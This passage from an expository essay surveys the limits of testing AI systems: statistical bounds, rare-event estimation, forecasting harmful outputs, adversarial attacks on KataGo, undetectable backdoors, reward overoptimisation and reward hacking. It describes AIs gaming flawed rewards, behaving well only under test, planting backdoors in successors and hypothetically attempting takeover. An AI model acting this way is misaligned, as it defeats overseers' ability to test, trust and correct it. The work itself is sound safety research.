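The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without injuring a bile duct can rule out a risk above about 1%, but not a risk of 0.5%.

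An AI that has passed 10,000 tests could, by the same rule, still fail up to 0.03% of the time, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion, its developers would need three billion tests without a failure. They would also need a reliable way to judge three billion answers, because any failure the grader missed would be counted as a pass. Whether 300,000 failures would matter depends on how bad each one is and whether anyone can repair the damage.

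The rule gives only an upper bound, and the true failure rate may be zero. But random tests can't distinguish a system that never fails from Coral's program, which fails on one input in 10<sup>2300</sup>. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. A set of 10,000 test questions might be 100 questions, each reworded 100 times. If failure depends on the topic and not on the wording, the developers have in effect run 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.

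### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

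In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for such rates. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. The first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear if one copy were tested, or 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take 30 billion hours without a failure.

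Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different method. They asked what an observer should believe about a program after watching it run for a time t<sub>0</sub> without failing. If the observer started with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

So the observer should give even odds that the program will last as long again as it already has. For even odds of another billion hours, the observer must first see the program run for a billion hours. For an AI that has passed 10,000 tests, the formula gives about a 1 in 100,000 chance that the next billion uses will all go well.

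Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, but a more confident observer doesn't learn much from testing either. In one of their examples, a buyer wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. A test with no failures is enough only if the buyer was already 46% confident before it began, so nearly all of the buyer's confidence must come from something other than the test.

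Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which testers removed six bugs from a program. The chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing tends to find the most frequent bugs first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

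These calculations apply to programs that run continuously and that testers can't run much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing would take only 16 days for a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. AI developers can also run many copies of a model at once, so they can do far more tests than an aircraft maker could.

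### What else can count as evidence

Very reliable software does exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. People knew how reliable the exchanges were because many copies had been in service for a long time. It is difficult to know this before software enters service, and Littlewood and Strigini examined the other evidence a developer might offer.

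One kind of evidence is a good record with similar products. Suppose a company has used the same method to build ten programs, and all ten turned out to be extremely reliable. An observer who began with no opinion of the method should still give the eleventh program a one in twelve chance of falling short. This estimate assumes the new program resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

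Proofs can help too, but only if their assumptions hold, as bugs in verified compilers and distributed systems later showed. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining a good record, a failure-free test and a proof would give a developer a somewhat stronger case, but not one strong enough to establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

They were also doubtful about relying on several versions of a program. If three teams separately write versions of a program and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than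 independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

This is a problem for Pope's suggestion that developers could train several networks and have them check one another. Networks that learn from much the same data are likely to make mistakes on the same inputs, and tests may be too short to reveal this overlap. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. Testers could run them for 100 years, probably without seeing a joint failure, and might conclude that the versions failed independently. The system would then be over 300 times less reliable than they believed.

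Butler and Finelli concluded that anyone choosing between methods of building such software would have to rely on "extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning". This supports Yudkowsky's case for taking theoretical flaws seriously. If a system must fail less often than any test can measure, arguments about its design are among the few kinds of evidence available, and a known design flaw weakens those arguments.

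Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs, small changes to products that already work, and separate safety mechanisms, but did not conclude that designers must remove every flaw. They also suggested designing the surrounding system so that less reliable software would be enough. For example, British guidelines for nuclear power told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so a plant needs other protection as well. Yudkowsky would accept such protections only as a backup.

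### When use differs from testing

All these bounds assume that the system will encounter the same kinds of situations in use as in testing. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at a new site from tests at an old one.

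The rule of three can allow for a limited shift between testing and use. Suppose no situation is more than r times as common in use as in testing. The failure rate in use is then at most r times the rate in testing, so the upper bound after n tests without a failure becomes 3r/n. If r is 10, an AI that has passed 10,000 tests could fail up to 0.3% of the time.

If an AI passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests of the kind tested. To allow for a different mix of requests in use, they can multiply that bound by r, the largest factor by which any kind of request becomes more common. This allowance soon makes the bound useless. Suppose the AI always fails on one kind of request, which makes up a millionth of the test questions. Its developers have a 99% chance of running all 10,000 tests without seeing that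 request. If it later makes up 1% of requests, the AI fails ten million times in a billion uses. Here r is 10,000 and the bound is 300%, which rules out nothing. If use includes situations that could never have come up in testing, there is no finite r.

People can cause a shift of this kind by looking for prompts that make a chatbot break its rules, and an AI can cause one through its own search. Suppose testers check 10,000 actions at random from those open to an AI and find them all harmless. If one action in a million is harmful and also scores higher than the rest, an AI that picks the highest-scoring of a million random actions will choose a harmful one about 63% of the time. A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% of actions limits this shift, so r is at most 10 if developers test it on its base distribution.

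Developers can test the whole AI, including its search. The results remain informative as long as the search stays equally strong and has the same options. A more capable version does not meet this condition, even if everyone uses it in the same way. In the AIXI example, a version with a 50% chance of a successful takeover would pass every test, but a version with a 95% chance would attempt the takeover at the first opportunity.

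Software engineers face a milder form of this problem whenever they repair a program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. Engineers would have to run the repaired program for a long time to be confident that the repair hadn't made it worse. A newly trained AI model differs from its predecessor by much more than a bug fix, so strictly speaking its developers can't count any of the time spent testing the predecessor.

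The hardest case is an AI that can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then, because its behaviour in tests doesn't show how it will behave in use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe a possible approach. Testers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough that anything the AI might meet in use has at least a tiny probability, then estimate how likely the AI is to do something catastrophic on an input drawn from it. Random testing can't measure very small probabilities, so Wu and Hilton looked for methods that could.

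### Searching for failures

Testers can do better than random sampling if they know where failures are likely. Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion, and all the failures are in one type of input, which makes up a millionth of the total. One input in a thousand of that type then fails, so a tester who draws 10,000 of them will see about ten failures. Multiplying the observed rate of one in a thousand by a millionth gives the overall rate of one in a billion. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Any method of finding failures can be used this way to estimate how common they are, provided that the tester can calculate how much more often the method produces each input than ordinary use would.

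Wu and Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested methods for estimating the probability of rare events in three small language models. Each event was the model choosing one particular token, which is a word or piece of a word, as its next output. They ran each model more than four billion times on random inputs to measure how often it produced each token, and selected tokens that appeared for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

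Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the token, using gradients to see which changes to the input made the token more likely. One of these was adapted from a technique for finding prompts that make chatbots break their rules. Another method recorded the numbers inside the network just before each output, without searching for inputs that produced the token. It split each record into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 runs into about four billion artificial records, and the method counted how many of those would produce the token.

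Both search methods were more accurate than the one based on the model's internals, which was more accurate than random sampling. Wu and Hilton were still more interested in internals, because a search gives no useful estimate if it can't find a failure. Their example is a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, but someone who understands the function can estimate the chance of that hash by treating the output as random. Estimating the chance of a failure that well hidden would only be possible by reasoning about how the model works.

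The experiment was much simpler than the failures people worry about. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and the "failure" was a single token, which a developer could easily filter out. Dangerous behaviour by a real AI would probably involve long answers or a series of actions.

In a follow-up from Johns Hopkins University, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that for the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no input that produced them and so estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected for this with an adjustment based on the true rates, which nobody would know in practice. The method based on internals tended to overestimate the probability, because two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent.

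Parulekar and Liu instead broke the rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method starts with a sample of the numbers inside the network, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the sample passes each stage, nine stages reach a one-in-a-billion event. On a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the best earlier one on two of the three small models and nearly tied with it on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it was less prone to underestimate. Developers who want to rule out a catastrophe would therefore have reason to prefer the less accurate estimate. The new method still depends on a simplified model of the network's internals, which may be wrong in precisely those rare cases.

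### Forecasting from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied larger models and more realistic failures. They noted that evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while people send deployed models billions of queries a day. Their method gets more information from each question by measuring how likely the model is to fail on it. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary test will almost certainly record a pass. Knowing that probability is still useful, because a slightly different request may have a higher one.

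They then used extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Let p be the chance that a query produces the harmful answer. For the riskiest queries, they expected −ln p to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in a small sample and extended it to larger numbers of queries. In the invented example below, a developer has measured the first two rows with 1,000 queries. Between those rows, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes that it keeps falling by the same proportion.

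| Riskiest query in | Chance of a harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and, for each one, had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making it. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

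They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, under 100,000 sets of instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

The method can reveal a risk that no single query would show. If each of a million queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one almost certainly will.

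This forecast improves on the rule of three, which could only have put an upper limit on the risk, but it relies on more assumptions. It assumes that the riskiest queries in the small sample already follow the pattern that holds across many more queries, which Jones and colleagues checked only for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled. They did not study distribution shift, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. The method also assumes that risk rises gradually from one query to the next. If a model fails only when a prompt contains one particular code word, prompts without the word may give no sign of the failure, and the forecast will miss it.

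Developers can also search directly for prompts that cause a failure, as researchers have searched for moves that defeat superhuman Go programs. Jones and colleagues warn that a search may miss a failure because it covers the wrong prompts, or may find one too rare to come up in practice. The second problem matters less if users, or the AI itself, are also searching for such prompts.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

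Even the best search cannot find some flaws. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for sabotaged networks in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a program for approving loans, and the company hides a backdoor in it, a secret way to control its decisions. The company can then charge applicants to learn which tiny changes to their details, perhaps to the last digits of the amount they want, will guarantee approval.

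The bank may be unable to find the backdoor by testing the program. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, so that no efficient test of its answers will find even one input on which the sabotaged version differs from the original. For certain simple kinds of network, they also proved that even an examiner who can read the whole network and all its training data can't efficiently tell whether it has a backdoor. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems.

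Therefore, no efficient test can certify every safe network and reject every unsafe one. Suppose a training method made classifiers completely resistant to small changes in their input. If a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor while appearing to use that method, no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored classifier from a resistant one, even though a small change to any input could flip the backdoored classifier's answer. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend other protections, such as checking that the training was done honestly or adding random noise to the inputs.

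But the theorem does not show that accidental flaws are equally well hidden. The backdoor is undetectable because somebody designed it so that finding it without a secret key is as hard as breaking a code. Ordinary training has no such designer or key. It also produces many flaws that are easy to find, such as wrong answers to slightly altered inputs, which researchers have found in networks of all kinds. Even deliberate sabotage is often detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a backdoor planted by tampering with the training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical defences can pick up its traces.

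An accidental flaw could still be very hard to find, as in the model that computes a hash, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this of a typical network. The theorem would apply more directly if an AI with bad intentions helped train its successor, because that AI could be the dishonest trainer.

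## Experiments that increase the optimisation pressure

Ordinary training can leave a serious flaw that years of use do not reveal. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals have used it to practise and to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and found two weaknesses that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited before.

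In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

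The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it could not see the network's weights. It started against early versions of KataGo that were weak enough for it to beat sometimes, and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. Like Coral's attacker in MIRI's dialogue, it got feedback from each attempt, and KataGo could not adapt.

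### Two ways to beat KataGo

The first weakness was that KataGo passed too early. The attacker secured one small corner and left a few stones scattered over the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo had learned, an area that still contains enemy stones earns no points, so the attacker won with its corner. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

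Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule that KataGo may not pass until passing can no longer affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games, and KataGo remained about as strong as before. The repair was good because it covered every version of the trick, not only the positions the attacker had used. But when Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the repaired program, the attacker found a completely different weakness.

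The new attacker lets KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with records of the games, describes one in which the attacker began its encirclement at move 74 and took more than 100 moves to complete it. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with straightforward moves and won by a huge margin. In these games KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, and often until one move before.

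This attacker won all 1,048 of its games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of its games when the repaired KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search helped KataGo only slowly, and the attacker still won 82% of 50 games against the original KataGo with a million visits and 72% of 50 games with ten million, a setting that would take over an hour a move on a fast home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

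Both attackers play well only against opponents with these particular flaws and lose to human amateurs, so they did not beat KataGo by becoming better at Go. The result is strong evidence for the second step of Yudkowsky's argument, that a search can find failures that ordinary use does not produce. It is also evidence for the third step, since the people who had just repaired one weakness did not foresee the next.

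People can use the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned it by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anybody. Other players have used the attack to defeat several other leading Go programs. The attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, also beat two of these, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

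### Why the ring causes an error

David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks that Go networks learn a faulty method for deciding whether a group is safe. Roughly, he imagines the network tracing the group in every direction to its ends and adding up the features that keep it safe, such as the empty points next to it. This works for a group that branches like a tree. But a ring has no end, so a network using this method could count the same points more than once and greatly overestimate the group's safety.

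Wu supports this explanation with edited positions. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he argues that KataGo handles similar problems correctly when there is no large ring and fails consistently when there is one. If he breaks the ring but keeps the inner group surrounded, the error usually disappears. Wang and colleagues found a related difference inside the network when they compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The network's internal activity was similar for both positions up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Training KataGo against the attack changed its activity in much the same places.

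None of this identifies the method the network uses. When a forum member objected in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that nobody had examined the networks' internals to check, Wu, posting as lightvector, agreed, "Definitely it's not proven!" He added that he had tested other Go networks a couple of years earlier and found that they had a lot of trouble with such groups. The flaw was a good example of what Felten calls a harmless failure. An expert knew about it and it hardly ever came up in normal games, but it became decisive once someone trained a program to look for ways to win.

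### Attempts at a repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits, still by building rings but in a slightly different way.

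Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences. They first attacked newer KataGo networks, which had practised against rings for longer and from more starting positions. They then trained their own KataGo network through nine rounds. In each round, the network learned to beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker learned to beat the network. Games against an attacker made up 18% of the network's practice games in these rounds. Finally, they trained a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large groups.

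New attackers beat all three. The table also includes the earlier attacks by Wang and colleagues.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | ring | 96% | 4,096 |
| Practice against rings, to May 2023 | altered ring | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, to December 2023 | "gift" trick | 91% | 512 |
| The same, to December 2023 | altered ring | 65% | 4,096 |
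| The same, to May 2024 | larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring with a small inner group | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | long ring | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer | ring with small groups inside | 78% | 65,536 |

In the "gift" trick, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It then needs to recapture one stone, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group that the attacker had lost can come back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would have been a mistake even without the rule.

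The defences did help. After each round, the defended network beat the attacker it had trained against, usually winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The long-ring attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where its training stalled. The gift trick also became less effective as KataGo searched more, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the altered ring's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the non-profit FAR.AI, says that finding new attacks took more computation than it had against an undefended KataGo.

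Still, the gift attacker needed only 6% as much computation as the program it beat, and the long-ring attacker less than 5%. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Most of the computation in the nine rounds went into finding the next attack, which took 18 times as much as learning to resist it. They conclude that attackers have the advantage, although a defender that could generate attacks with much less computation might be able to train against enough of them.

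### A wrong algorithm or a gap in training

Yudkowsky says that a weird special case matters because it shows the designer has the wrong algorithm. One could reply that KataGo had simply seen too few rings, and more examples would teach it to handle them. The results against fixed attackers support this reply, since KataGo learned to defeat them from a tiny share of its practice games.

But a shortage of examples does not seem to be KataGo's only problem, because nine rounds of ring attacks did not teach it about rings in general. The network learned to handle the rings it had met, but failed when the attacker changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Human players find these variations subtle and about equally easy to defend against. The same weakness appears in Go programs that different teams trained separately, and in the transformer. At 512 visits, the transformer lost 2.5%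 of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer.

The two explanations are compatible. The evidence suggests that the network judges groups by a faulty rule, and that it does so because self-play rarely penalises the error. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spot, so nothing in training leads either side to build a ring and attack it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, though they can't exclude a more general weakness of deep learning. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have produced strong players of poker and the board game Stratego, but they tested neither.

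So the special case did reveal a wrong algorithm, but the network had learned it in training and nobody had written it. A programmer could repair TimSort by correcting a line, because the mistaken assumption was written into the code. KataGo's developers can change the practice games, the network or the training method, but must then run experiments to find out which rule the network has learned. Yudkowsky's advice to fix the design is harder to follow here than in his examples, because nobody has yet shown which part of the design is at fault.

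The evidence from 2026 is thin. Volunteers are still training KataGo, and the strongest network on its site dates from April 2026, almost two years after the newest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. The site's update log covers stronger networks, larger boards and software fixes, but has no entry about rings. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese professional who had lost to the program AlphaGo, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing like an idiot, even after giving the program nine stones. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports him saying that the method came from people who had trained deliberately foolish programs to beat strong ones. His description fits the ring attack, but he didn't demonstrate it against a named version.

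A better-documented human victory has little to do with the flaw. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 after starting with two extra stones. He won the last game by concentrating on territory, which is ordinary Go. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, so the match suggests that KataGo's lead over the best players is smaller than they believed. Shin was not confident he could repeat the result.

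### Optimising against a reward model

KataGo faced an opponent trained to defeat it. A chatbot's reward model comes under optimisation pressure without such an opponent, because the chatbot's training searches for answers that score highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the classic measurement of how that search affects the quality of the answers.

Such a measurement is expensive because people would have to judge a very large number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a chatbot against a proxy and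 checked at each stage how the gold model scored its answers.

They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original, the gold score follows these curves:

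best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The number α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly the benefit disappears. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so anyone who knows α and β can calculate the gold score for any number of answers, n. The score is highest when d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

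The table gives invented examples in which α is 1. A score of 0 is the average before optimisation.

| Answers to choose from | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.50 | 2.47 |

With the worse proxy, the best result comes from choosing among about 1,400 answers, and choosing among more gives a worse result. Halving β doubles the highest possible score, and reaching that score then takes a choice among about 200 billion answers, far more than anybody would try.

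Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is good evidence for the formula within this range, but a billion answers would be a much longer extrapolation.

The paper attributes most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. These might include answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy could not explain the fall, because it only makes the gains smaller.

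### What reduces the damage

The true score fell less under optimisation when the proxy was larger. As the proxy's size increased, α and β changed smoothly, and in reinforcement learning α stayed almost constant while β fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. These results weaken the case that stronger optimisation must make things worse, because developers can improve the measure along with the search. The true score also fell gradually and predictably, so a developer who could occasionally check it would know roughly when to stop.

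A larger chatbot did not exploit the proxy more, either, although the researchers compared only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger chatbot gained less from the optimisation because its answers were better to begin with.

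Penalising the KL divergence did not help in these experiments. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though according to the paper, other settings might give a different result. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same optimisation pressure under both methods.

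Replacing the proxy during training looks more promising on paper. Suppose developers divide the training into k stages and train a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one. Each stage covers a distance of d/k, so if α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra gain from the new proxies is β × d × ln k. With ten stages, ln k is 2.3. The paper did not test this formula, which can't be right for an unlimited number of stages because the predicted gain would also be unlimited.

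Because the gold model's scores are true by definition, the experiment also can't detect answers that fool the gold model itself. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Gao and his co-authors thought their chatbots were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can.

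Developers have since adopted methods that skip the reward model and train a chatbot directly on comparisons between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods have the same problem. As the chatbot moved away from the original, its answers, judged by GPT-4, improved and then got worse. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, so the data do not show which formula is right. Smaller chatbots and those kept closer to the original relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

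Researchers are still working out the basic quantities. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiments as its closest precedent and notes that they gave no explicit law for how the amount of comparison data affects the result. The rise and fall has now appeared under several training methods, but the numbers come from particular models and judges, so a developer can't use them to calculate how far it is safe to optimise a chatbot in 2026.

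### Sudden changes in larger agents

A smooth decline gives developers some warning, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found some abrupt declines. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each flawed reward, using networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the agents' behaviour with the intended reward.

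For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true score fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly, at the size where the agent switched to a different strategy. Three of these sudden drops were in the traffic task, one was in the COVID task, and the other two tasks had none.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controls a car joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys but reward a high average speed. Smaller networks learn to join the motorway, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. The many cars already on the motorway no longer have to slow down, so the average speed rises, but the average journey takes much longer because the stationary car never arrives.

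The COVID agent's reward left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were public signs of an outbreak. This kept both intensive care numbers and the average level of restrictions low. Whether that is a failure depends on how much political cost matters. Pan and colleagues included that cost in the true reward, but another designer might have preferred the larger networks' policy.

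The results for *Riverraid* were more reassuring. One reward encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true aim was to score points. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane stationary at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

The type of mistake in the reward seems to have mattered. Four of the nine rewards covered the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of those led to a lower true score in larger networks. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured it in only part of the system, and four of those led to lower true scores in larger networks. Nine cases chosen by the researchers can't establish a general rule, and wrong weights are not always safe. In one *Riverraid* test with a wrongly weighted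 reward, longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it.

Pan and colleagues also made the agents more capable in ways other than increasing their size. When they let a traffic agent control its acceleration more precisely, the flawed reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. Giving the COVID agent more test results had a similar, slightly weaker effect. In most of their tasks the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated, so a developer who checked the correlation would have had little reason to worry.

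These findings differ from the 2022 reward-model experiments, in which a larger chatbot did no more damage than a smaller one. This may be because both chatbots had already learned from large amounts of text and were compared at points where further training had changed them equally. Pan and colleagues trained their agents on simulated tasks where a large network might be able to use a strategy, such as parking the car, that a small one could not. The effect of greater capability on how badly an AI exploits its reward therefore depends on whether the added ability makes a new exploit possible.

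Shah's hope of learning from small failures is less secure when a flaw appears only in larger networks. Tests of a smaller traffic network would have shown a car joining the motorway normally, and Pan and colleagues say there was little warning before the change. But a designer could have found this flaw without training any network, by asking how average speed might rise while journeys became longer. The car stopping on the slip road is the kind of improbable-looking special case that Yudkowsky tells designers to take seriously, and training produced it as soon as the network was large enough.

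Pan and colleagues proposed detecting such changes by comparing each new agent with an older, trusted one that performs moderately well. They released several simple detectors for the traffic and COVID tasks. Unlike a list of forbidden tricks, this comparison does not require anyone to predict the exploit, but it must distinguish a harmful new strategy from one that is merely better.

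## Unforeseen failures in frontier AI systems

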